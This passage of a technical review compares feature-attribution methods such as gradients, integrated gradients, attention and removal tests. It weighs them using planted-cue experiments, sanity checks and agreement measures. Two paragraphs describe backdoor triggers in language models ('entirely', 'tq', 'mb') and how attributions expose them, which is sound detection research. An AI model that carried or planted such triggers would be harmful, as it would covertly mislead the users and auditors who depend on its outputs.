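Saliency found these shortcuts even though BERT had learned them almost perfectly, which is also evidence against the concern that a gradient screen drops whatever the model has learned best. Saliency may have succeeded because a ranking depends only on relative sizes. When the final probability is close to 1, the last step of the network shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor, so the tokens keep their order. Saliency therefore gave the same results for probabilities as for raw scores. IG's results differed between the two because the factor changes along its path. Saturation inside the network could still change the order.

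The rule for turning a token's gradient vector into one score mattered as much as the attribution method. Averaging the vector's components, which lets positive and negative values cancel, cut saliency's precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues blame averaging for the 12–13% accuracy that another study reported on one-word shortcuts. Their own figures come from one training run per model, and they warn that models of other sizes or depths may behave differently.

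### Simulated tables

For tabular data, Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated outcomes from a sum of separate effects:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j\, g(X_j) + \varepsilon$$

Here $g$ sets the shape of the effects and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The true contribution of feature $j$ to a row is $\beta_j\, g(x_j)$. The researchers trained networks on such data and measured how closely each feature's attribution scores tracked its true contributions across 1,000 test rows.

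Plain gradients did no better than guessing on continuous features. If the effect is $2x$, the true contribution varies from row to row, but the gradient is 2 everywhere. IG with the feature means as its baseline tracked the contributions closely. Gradient × input came close for linear effects and did much worse for curved ones.

The ranking of methods changed when Koenen and Wright asked which features mattered at all. They simulated 20 features, ten of which had no effect, and checked whether each method ranked the other ten highest. Gradients were nearly perfect for linear effects and categorical features, even with little training data, and also did well for nonlinear effects. IG with a single baseline was clearly weaker. Mean-baseline IG gives an important feature a score near zero in any row where that feature is at its mean, so the feature can fall out of that row's top ten. Methods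 that average over many baselines, such as DeepSHAP, did well on both questions.

Gradients were good at identifying which features matter, which is what a screen has to do. In these simulations, a user who checked the gradient's choices against single-baseline IG would have rejected some correct ones. The simulations had no interacting or correlated features, so they don't cover cases like the phrase "not bad", where the words interact.

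### Image regions and single pixels

Another approach is to build a network in which parts of the image cannot affect the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid. They processed each photograph separately, with its own classifier, so the score for one photograph could not depend on the other three, and any attribution to them was an error.

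Gradients and IG both did almost perfectly, which was nearly guaranteed because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero and IG averages those zeros. The test did reveal a flaw in Grad-CAM, which combines a late layer's activation maps using averaged gradients. When two photographs in the grid showed the same class, Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could have affected the score.

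When an ordinary network processed the whole grid at once, gradients and IG both did badly at the pixel level. Positive scores were nearly as common outside the correct photograph as inside it. Some of the scores outside it may have been right, since the other photographs could now affect the output. In one grid, features of a dog in the lower right influenced the network's output for a different breed in the upper left. Blurring the IG maps improved them greatly, which suggests that the scores of single pixels are noisy but their local averages are informative. The grids cannot show whether a method picks the right pixels within a photograph.

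*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) tests attributions to single pixels with an artificial function of two pixel values. The output is 1 when both pixels equal 127. At all other points on a coarse grid, it is a random number between 0 and 0.5, and a smooth surface joins the points. Both pixels are essential at the peak, because changing either one to another grid value cuts the output by at least half.

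Saliency and gradient × input give both pixels zero because the surface is flat at its peak. IG's scores must sum to at least 0.5, so they can't both be zero. But on some of the random surfaces, IG gives one pixel zero because its score depends on the surface along the whole path from the baseline. Removing the pixels one at a time would identify both. The example proves that such failures are possible, but it doesn't show that they are common, because these surfaces are far more jagged than anything a network is likely to learn.

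Kapishnikov and colleagues found that IG scores were more reliable when summed over regions than for single pixels, which is consistent with the effect of blurring on the grids. Their method, XRAI, is built on these sums.

### Ground truth that people drew

Some benchmarks use "ground truth" to mean human annotation. In *IG²*, which proposes a variant of IG with a different path and baseline, Zhuo and Ge (2024) scored several methods on ImageNet photographs by area under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 1 means every pixel in the annotated region outranks every pixel outside it, and random scores would give about 0.5. Plain gradients scored 0.482, IG 0.536 and KernelSHAP 0.747.

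These scores seem to support the usual ordering of screen and validator, but they measure plausibility, since the annotated regions are outlines that people drew around the objects. KernelSHAP also had an advantage because it scored patches of neighbouring pixels together, which Zhuo and Ge say concentrates its scores in small areas. The ranking of gradients and IG also varied by dataset. Gradients led by 0.748 to 0.705 on photographs of faces, but IG led by 0.732 to 0.570 on maps of defects in silicon wafers.

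Zhuo and Ge also used synthetic data for which they could compute exact Shapley values. The correlation with these values was 0.714 for IG, 0.814 for IG averaged over many baselines, and 0.901 for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP's lead is expected because it is designed to estimate Shapley values. The comparison did not include plain gradients.

### Scrambling the model

An easier check doesn't require a planted answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether its attribution maps changed. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. In another, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

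Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized.

In the IG and gradient × input maps, a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the scores kept their signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map regardless of what the network has learned. Someone who validates a saliency map by looking at an IG map could easily mistake the object's outline for confirmation.

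A method has to pass such checks to be useful for debugging, because a map that is the same for a trained and an untrained network can't explain what the trained one learned. But passing doesn't make a method faithful. A method that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and coloured the pixels accordingly would pass, because its maps would change completely with the weights, but they wouldn't show which pixels mattered. Plain gradients also pass, even though they miss saturated features. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that maps may also change because random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients.

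A method can also fail the test even when its maps are correct. If each image contains one object on a blank background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps could be correct for both. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) avoids this by putting a digit and a shape in each image and training one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backprop and plain gradients both passed this version of the test.

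### Cues the user does not know about

In most planted-answer experiments, the researchers know which cue to look for, but an auditor often doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

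To confirm that a model relied on the cue, the researchers added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the cue's class. In normal models, fewer than 10% switched.

They then compared attribution maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1.

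| Task | Saliency, model uses tag | IG, model uses tag | Saliency, model ignores tag | IG, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-ray | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-ray | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Dog breed | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Both methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, and often highlighted it almost as much when the model did not. IG would therefore have confirmed many of saliency's false positives. For the blurred background, none of the methods reliably showed that the model depended on it.

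The similarity measure is also insensitive. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, applied it to artificial maps and found that pure noise scored 0.965, while a perfect map scored 1.000. The measure could therefore hide a real difference between saliency and IG.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed model for use. Participants saw maps from SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. For spurious models, the median rating was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants knew about possible cues. The only group that clearly rejected the spurious models, with a median rating of 2, knew about the possible cues and used TCAV, which measures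 a model's dependence on concepts that the user names in advance.

The maps may contain more information than people can see in them. Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks with a planted cue and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their heat-maps. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was added noise, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to between 84% and 90% on heat-maps of images from the affected class that did not contain the cue. But an auditor could not easily use this approach, because it requires many networks trained with and without the cue that the auditor is trying to discover.

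Someone who already suspects a tag doesn't need attribution to test it. They can paste the tag onto other images and count how many predictions change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues established the right answer. A screen is most useful earlier, when it might lead someone to suspect the tag, but the participants' ratings give little sign that gradient maps do this.

### Weaker cues and newer language models

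A made-up token that always determines the label is an unusually easy cue. If a method misses it, there is little reason to trust the method with subtler cues, but a method that finds it may still miss those. On the LSTM, for example, gradient × input had a precision of 1.00 for every one-token shortcut but only 0.35 for the context shortcut in full film reviews. The right answer is also known only for the planted tokens, not for the rest of the text.

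Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted more realistic cues in the reviews used to train GPT-2, an early generative language model, as a film-review classifier. They replaced actors' names so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. This affected just 0.3% of the training reviews, but accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the "negative" actor. With a weaker cue, where a name matched its usual label only 80% of the time and appeared in about 0.1% of reviews, accuracy fell by 4 percentage points. Researchers can vary a cue's frequency and reliability to find out how weak it has to be before a screen misses it, which tests with perfect shortcuts cannot show.

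In the same experiment, Eshuijs and colleagues copied internal activations from one run of the model into another to see which parts carried the effect of the name. A few attention heads in the late layers carried most of it, and the main one attended more to the planted names than to random ones. An attention screen that averages over all heads could dilute that signal. Copying only the identified pathway reproduced 57% of the accuracy drop on positive reviews and 69% of the rise on negative ones, so the explanation was incomplete even though the cue was planted.

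Backdoor attacks also provide a known right answer, because the attacker trains a model to respond to a secret trigger word. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a sentence in which "brilliant" mattered most until the trigger "entirely" was added. Both the attention weights and an IG-based score then shifted to the trigger in certain attention heads. Attention and IG agreed on the correct answer only in those heads, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would first have to find them.

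*Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) detects triggers in BERT with a score that combines attention and gradients. The triggers were meaningless strings such as "tq" and "mb", and they stood out clearly from the normal words. Because the score is combined, we can't tell whether attention or gradients made them stand out. Nonsense strings are also easier to recognise as suspicious than an ordinary word like "entirely".

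Natural shortcuts can also overlap with legitimate evidence. Bastings and colleagues cite film-review classifiers that largely ignore the rest of the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", which is good evidence of what the reviewer thought. The rating's meaning depends on several tokens together, since "3" means something different in "3 out of 5". Without a planted answer to check against, an auditor would have to change the rating and see whether the prediction changes accordingly.

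## Removal tests: is the validator more faithful than the screen?

Most models contain no planted cue, so nobody knows in advance which features their predictions depend on. Researchers can still compare attribution methods on these models by removing each method's top-ranked features and measuring how much the output changes. If IG, the validator, is more faithful than the screen, removing its top features should change the output more than removing the screen's top features.

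### Measures based on removal

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define the two most common measures. If $T$ is the set of top-ranked features and $F(T)$ is the output when only those features remain, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus T}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = F(x) - F(T)$$

A high comprehensiveness score means the model needed the features. A low sufficiency score means the features were nearly enough by themselves, so lower is better for sufficiency.

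Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give opposite results for the same attribution. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when both "not" and "bad" are present, and an attribution picks out "not". Deleting "not" takes the output to 0, so comprehensiveness is 1, the best possible score. Keeping only "not" also takes the output to 0, so sufficiency is 1, the worst possible score. If either word alone were enough, both scores would be 0, the worst for comprehensiveness and the best for sufficiency.

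Both measures also depend on how many features $T$ contains. With a deletion curve, the researcher doesn't have to choose a single number. They remove features one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, and plot the output, which should fall quickly. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds the top features first, so the output should rise quickly. The area under or over the curve gives one score for the whole ranking. Studies differ in whether a high or low area is good, and Sarpong and Commey note that the results depend strongly on what replaces the removed features.

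### Retraining to correct for unnatural inputs

A large drop in output can mean that the removed pixels were important, or only that the network was not trained on images with grey holes. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) to distinguish between these explanations. The test removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, retrains the network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the retrained network learned from images with such holes, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. The researchers repeated the training five times for each method and fraction of pixels removed, and ran the same procedure with random rankings.

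Accuracy fell much further without retraining than with it, so much of the apparent effect of removal came from damage to the inputs rather than from the information lost. After retraining, the rankings from integrated gradients (IG) did no better than random ones.

Other researchers also obtained poor ROAR results for IG. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) removed the pixels that IG ranked highest from the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone, so the 30% that IG ranked lowest were enough to classify the images. A possible reason is that the main features of the object were still visible after the top pixels were removed, which *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) observed for IG, plain gradients and gradient × input.

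Neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, so removing scattered pixels loses little. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, smoothing another method's maps improved its ROAR score, which supports this explanation. IG's poor results may therefore be due more to its speckled maps than to a failure to find the right part of the image.

ROAR has two other weaknesses. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue, such as a bird-shaped hole where a bird was removed. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR scores a series of new networks, so it reveals more about the information in the dataset than about the original network, and an auditor can't use it to find out what that network relied on. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital tag although the bones also show the diagnosis.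 Once the tag is removed, a retrained network can learn to use the bones and lose no accuracy, which would make a correct attribution to the tag look wrong.

### Comparing the screens with random words

A second way to handle unnatural inputs is to keep the model unchanged and add a control input that is damaged equally. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares the tokens that an attribution picks with random sets of the same size. If keeping random tokens preserves the prediction just as well, the attribution has done no better than chance.

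Their main experiments cover two kinds of screen: gradients, and attention weights averaged over all layers and heads. They used seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks, with 500 examples of each:

- the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews (SST-2)
- the sentiment of full film reviews (IMDB)
- whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI)
- the topic of a news item (AG News)

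For each example they kept the top 20% of tokens and removed the rest, so the experiment measures sufficiency. They removed tokens either by deletion, which shortens the text, or by retrieval infill, which replaces each unwanted token with one from another example after filtering out words that suggest a label. Infill keeps the text at its original length, but the result is still incoherent.

The share of the prediction that survives is

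$$R = \frac{F(T) - F(\varnothing)}{F(x) - F(\varnothing)}$$

where $F(\varnothing)$ is the output for an empty text. The win rate is the percentage of 50 random token sets that retain a smaller share than the attribution's tokens do. A useless attribution should win about half the time. Basu and Chakraborty call a win rate above 60% faithful, 55–60% weakly faithful, 50–55% near-random and anything below 50% anti-faithful, meaning worse than random.

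In one worked example, a model gives the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive-sentiment score of 0.78 and an empty text a score of 0.50. Selecting words by attention yields "gorgeous" and "seductive".

| | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Text after removal | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Positive score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Share retained | 0.22 / 0.28 = 79% | 0.11 / 0.28 = 39% |
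| Random sets beaten | 46 of 50 (92%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

The retained share halves even though the model, phrase and chosen words are the same. Basu and Chakraborty label the second result "weakly faithful", but 68% is above their 60% threshold, so both results should count as faithful.

Neither result is strong evidence by itself. ICE computes a p-value by adding one to the number of random sets that do at least as well and dividing by 51, which gives 0.10 for deletion and 0.33 for infill. The phrase's five words form only ten pairs, so about one random draw in ten will be "gorgeous" and "seductive" again. A win rate of 92% is therefore about as high as this phrase allows. The average over 500 examples is much more informative.

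Under deletion, the average win rate was below 50% for 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and screen. Fourteen of the 18 used gradient screens, half of all the gradient combinations. The gradients often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. For one phrase with the adjectives "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive", the gradient of Llama 3.1 picked "a", which beat none of the random sets.

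The count of 18 somewhat overstates the problem. Nine of these win rates are within five points of 50%, and the published 95% intervals for the less extreme results extend about that far in each direction. The other nine are more clearly worse than random, and eight of those came from gradient screens. Gradients also produced the highest win rate in the study, 97.2% for Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI, so a screen's performance on one task does little to predict its reliability on another.

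Switching from deletion to infill moved five of Basu and Chakraborty's 28 attention results across the 55% line, four downwards and one upwards. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention's win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6% while the gradient's barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. Attention therefore looks slightly better than the gradient under deletion but far worse under infill. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, attention scored 77% under both methods, which is much better evidence that it had found tokens the model uses.

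On long reviews, infill usually gave higher win rates than deletion, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves badly degraded text. Masking did worst. In a smaller test on GPT-2, attention's win rate was 59.8% with deletion but 12.9% when an unknown-word token replaced the removed words. Rewording GPT-2's instructions also lowered attention's win rate on SST-2, from 72.7% to 43.4%.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance. By this definition, the claim that "attention is faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies the interventions.

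The random control matters at least as much as the removal method. In a separate experiment, Basu and Chakraborty removed steps from models' written reasoning and compared raw comprehensiveness scores with win rates in 120 settings. The two measures disagreed in 53 of them, and in 49 of those the raw score was favourable while the win rate was not. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 because removing almost anything would have changed the answer, but the win rate was only 19%.

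These results justify checking a screen, but they don't show that IG is the right check. Basu and Chakraborty left IG out of the main experiments because it needed too much memory on the larger models, but they did test it on BERT, with mixed results. The tokens IG selected retained more of the prediction than the gradient's on SST-2 (0.49 against 0.39), much less on IMDB (0.15 against 0.52), and about the same on the other three datasets. IG's significance rate against random tokens was 0% on all five datasets, while the gradient's reached 57% on IMDB.

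### IG against the screens on language models

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence for IG in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They replace token embeddings with zero vectors and track the probability of the correct next token. Disruption is the area under the probability curve as they remove the top-ranked tokens, so lower is better. Recovery is the area when they keep only the top-ranked tokens, so higher is better. The total score is recovery minus disruption.

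The table shows the totals for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Known 1000 (completing factual statements), SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) and IMDb reviews.

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| IG | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |

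Gradient × input barely beats random on two of the three datasets, and IG does much better than gradient × input on all three. Someone who screens with gradients on this model has good reason to prefer IG's scores when the two methods disagree.

Attention weights averaged over the model outscored IG on every dataset, even though they need only one forward pass, so someone who screens with attention does not gain faithfulness on these tests by validating with IG. The pattern was similar across five Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, where IG outscored both gradient screens in all 11 comparisons and mean attention outscored IG in ten. On the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, IG scored 9.10 on Known 1000, slightly below the random ranking's 9.79.

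Two other 2026 studies found little or no advantage for IG even over gradient × input. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compared the two methods on six smaller models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating German into English, with 1,000 passages per task. The researchers replaced each method's top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. IG with 20 steps was clearly better than gradient × input in one of the 12 combinations of model and task, clearly worse in six and about equal in five. On the passage task with Gemma-3 1B, where a more negative score is better, gradient × input scored −1.56, IG −0.69 and random tokens −0.42.

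The other study, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, first corrects a flaw in an existing test. In that test, a token's attribution score is its probability of surviving, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. On IMDb, random scores kept 80 words on average and IG kept 18. Random scores then beat IG on sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089, for no better reason than that. (Here and in the following results a higher sufficiency score is better.)

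The correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each text and method so that the average survival probability equals a common target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. All methods then keep the same expected number of tokens. With this correction, IG and gradient × input tied on sufficiency for Llama-3.1-8B at 0.504, against 0.427 for random scores, and gradient × input was slightly ahead on comprehensiveness, 0.878 to 0.864. On Mistral-7B, each method was narrowly ahead on one measure.

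The same study also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on three classification tasks, counting how often the predicted class changed. Gradient × input had better averages than IG in both tests on both models, though only by about 0.01 to 0.02. In the deletion test on IMDb, IG did slightly worse than random on both models.

Differences in how researchers computed IG might explain some of the conflict. *Jacobian Scopes* used 20 steps and the study with the corrected test used 16, which may be too few for networks this deep. More steps might not help, though, since Bastings and colleagues found no improvement on BERT between 100 and 1,000 steps. The models, tasks and measures also differ, so these results don't support a general ranking of the two methods.

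Two further comparisons add less than their conclusions suggest. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer language and vision-language models, reports that IG gave the most reliable attributions of the three gradient methods it tried. This supports IG over plain gradients for choosing where to steer, but the paper didn't compare IG with attention or removal. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, report that their own method far outperforms IG, but they scored the methods against GPT-4.1's ranking of the words by importance to the label, so their comparison measures plausibility. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between win rates and overlap with words that people had marked as important, so a good plausibility score is no evidence of faithfulness.

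### How flat stretches of the path distort IG

One possible reason for IG's uneven record is that the flat part of its path, where the output barely changes, can dominate the scores. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can happen even though IG also includes the part where the output rises, which is supposed to solve saturation.

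This seems impossible at first, because a flat output means the scores from that stretch must sum to nearly zero. But individual scores can be large and cancel each other. In this invented example, the output rises by 0.9 on the first stretch of the path and by only 0.1 on the rest:

| Part of the path | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising stretch | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Flat stretch | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
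| Full IG | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Both features contributed about equally to the rise, but full IG makes feature 2 look like evidence against the prediction. The scores sum exactly to the right total, so a completeness check would not reveal the problem.

Miglani and colleagues measured the effect in three image networks on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. They split the path at the first point $\alpha^*$ where the output had made 90% of its total rise. For the Inception-v3 network, this point was on average 28% of the way from the baseline to the photograph. The remaining 72% of the path accounted for only 10% of the rise, but the total magnitude of its scores was about 2.5 times that of the first part. The ratio was about 1.8 for the other two networks.

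The two parts also gave quite different maps, with a cosine similarity of only 0.26 on Inception-v3 (1 means identical proportions). The full IG map resembled the map from the flat part (0.88) more than the map from the rising part (0.63). Most of the total that IG distributes comes from the dim images near the baseline, but much of the variation between pixels comes from the flat part, where the output barely changes.

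The remedy, Split IG, stops the integral at $\alpha^*$:

$$\mathrm{SplitIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^{\alpha^*} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to 90% of the change in output. To test them, Miglani and colleagues removed pixels from the top of the ranking and, separately, from the bottom, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the ranking separates important pixels from unimportant ones more clearly.

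| Network | Rising part (Split IG) | Full IG | Flat part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 |

Split IG improved the area by 11–17%, and its maps changed less when the researchers added small amounts of noise to the image. The removal test used the same zero baseline as IG, without retraining, so it shares the problem of unnatural inputs. The test covered only image networks, so the improvement might not carry over to text.

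Split IG still depends on the baseline, perhaps more than full IG does, because its integral ends while the image is still dim. The diagnosis is still useful to anyone who runs IG. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path, both of which the software can record while it computes IG. If the output flattens early and the gradients remain large, the user should compare the full scores with Split IG before using them to overrule a screen.

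The opposite problem arises when the output is flat along the entire path. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives the example of an inactive unit that outputs zero everywhere from the baseline to the input, so IG scores every feature zero. Those scores are correct for that baseline, because the output doesn't change, but they don't show whether a slightly larger input would activate the unit. It is therefore worth checking, before running IG, that the input and the baseline produce substantially different outputs.

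### Choosing IG or a removal test as the second stage

The evidence that IG is more faithful than a gradient screen comes largely from removal tests. Anyone who trusts those tests to evaluate IG can apply them directly to the features the screen kept. With a shortlist of 20 tokens, this takes fewer passes than IG, and it works on models that provide outputs but no gradients.

The results from ICE suggest that a good removal test compares the shortlist with random sets of the same size, under at least two removal methods. Testing a group of 20 tokens against 50 random groups takes 51 runs per method. With two methods and one run on the intact text, the total is 103, about as many passes as IG needs with 50 steps. If the removal methods disagree, the auditor learns that the result depends on how the tokens are removed, which a single IG score would not show. When a natural substitution exists,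 such as swapping one actor's name for another, it is better still, because it leaves a normal review.

Removal is less suitable when the model has other ways to produce the same output. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that removing the selected source sentences has a limited effect on generated biographies, because a model can write plausible text from memory. Removing words one at a time also misses words that can stand in for each other, such as "wonderful" and "superb" in the same review. IG can help find such pairs, and the auditor can then delete both words together.

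On long inputs, searching for features that the screen missed also takes less compute with IG, because it doesn't need a separate run for each token. Tokens that rank high in IG but low in the screen are good candidates for a removal test. An unreliable IG score then adds only a few extra runs.

IG is easiest to defend as the validator when the baseline is a real alternative and the question is how to divide the difference between two outputs. A bank might ask why an applicant's predicted risk is 12 points higher than that of a particular approved applicant. If the model is smooth enough for IG to apply, IG divides exactly those 12 points among income, debt and the other columns. The effects of changing one column at a time generally don't add up to 12.

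The case for validating with IG is weaker for language models, where the usual baseline is a row of zero vectors or padding tokens. A gradient screen on Llama-3.1-8B would probably benefit from IG validation. An attention screen on the same model might already be more faithful than IG, so a low IG score alone would be a poor reason to discard a token that attention ranked highly.

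## How often methods agree, and what agreement shows

Validating one attribution with another, instead of with a removal test, measures how well the two methods agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence for the attribution if they would often have agreed anyway.

### Measuring agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, define six measures. Four of them compare the top $k$ features of each list, ranked by the size of the score regardless of its sign:

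- Feature agreement is the number of features in both top-$k$ lists, divided by $k$.
- Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both lists.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same sign and the same position.

The other two compare the order of all the features. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which for lists without ties is

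$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of features. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones.

Suppose two methods explain why a bank's model approved a loan:

| Feature | Score A | Rank A | Score B | Rank B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | −0.50 | 1 | +0.45 | 1 |
| Income | +0.40 | 2 | +0.20 | 3 |
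| Savings | +0.30 | 3 | +0.35 | 2 |
| Age | +0.10 | 4 | +0.05 | 5 |
| Years in job | −0.05 | 5 | −0.10 | 4 |

With $k = 3$, the six measures give very different values for this pair of lists. The last column shows the average for two random lists with random signs.

| Measure | Value | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Sign agreement | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Rank agreement | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.20 |
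| Signed rank agreement | 0/3 = 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | 0.80 | 0.00 |

If two top-$k$ lists are drawn at random from $n$ features, each feature in one list has probability $k/n$ of being in the other, so feature agreement by chance averages $k/n$. The lists have the same feature in a given position with probability $1/n$, so rank agreement averages $1/n$ for any $k$. If the signs are also random and must match, both averages are halved.

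Krishna and colleagues use $k = 5$ for a dataset with seven features, so two random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71. The score can't fall below 0.60, because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three. A feature agreement of 0.80 on this dataset is therefore only 30% of the way from the chance level to perfect agreement.

### Six methods on four datasets

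Krishna and colleagues compared plain gradients, gradient × input, IG, SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP). They used two tabular datasets. COMPAS describes criminal defendants by seven features, and the models predict whether a commercial algorithm rated each defendant as high risk. German Credit describes loan applicants by 20 features. They also explained an LSTM that sorts news items by topic and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet.

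On both tabular datasets, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with IG, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. On COMPAS, this held for every measure, every $k$ and both types of model with gradients (neural network and logistic regression).

The result for logistic regression is revealing because nobody disputes how that model works. For the linear score $F = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2$ at the input $(0.1, 4)$, the gradient gives 2 and 0.5, which ranks $x_1$ first. Gradient × input gives 0.2 and 2, which ranks $x_2$ first, and IG with a zero baseline gives the same scores. Both rankings are correct, since a small change in $x_1$ has four times the effect of an equal change in $x_2$, while $x_2$ contributes ten times as much to the output.

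An auditor who screens a table with plain gradients and validates with IG should therefore expect conflicts even when both methods work perfectly. Screening with gradient × input would produce far fewer conflicts, but mainly because its formula is so similar to IG's.

Rank agreement on COMPAS fell as $k$ grew. The rank agreement expected by chance doesn't depend on $k$, so the methods must have agreed more about the first few positions than about later ones. For the neural network, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants.

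Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which Krishna and colleagues attribute partly to its larger number of features. But some of that difference comes from the measures themselves, because the rank agreement expected by chance is 0.14 with seven features and 0.05 with 20. Krishna and colleagues later added tables with up to 128 features and used pairwise rank agreement and rank correlation, whose chance levels don't depend on the number of features. Disagreement did not change drastically, although LIME and KernelSHAP had much lower rank correlations with the other methods on the largest table.

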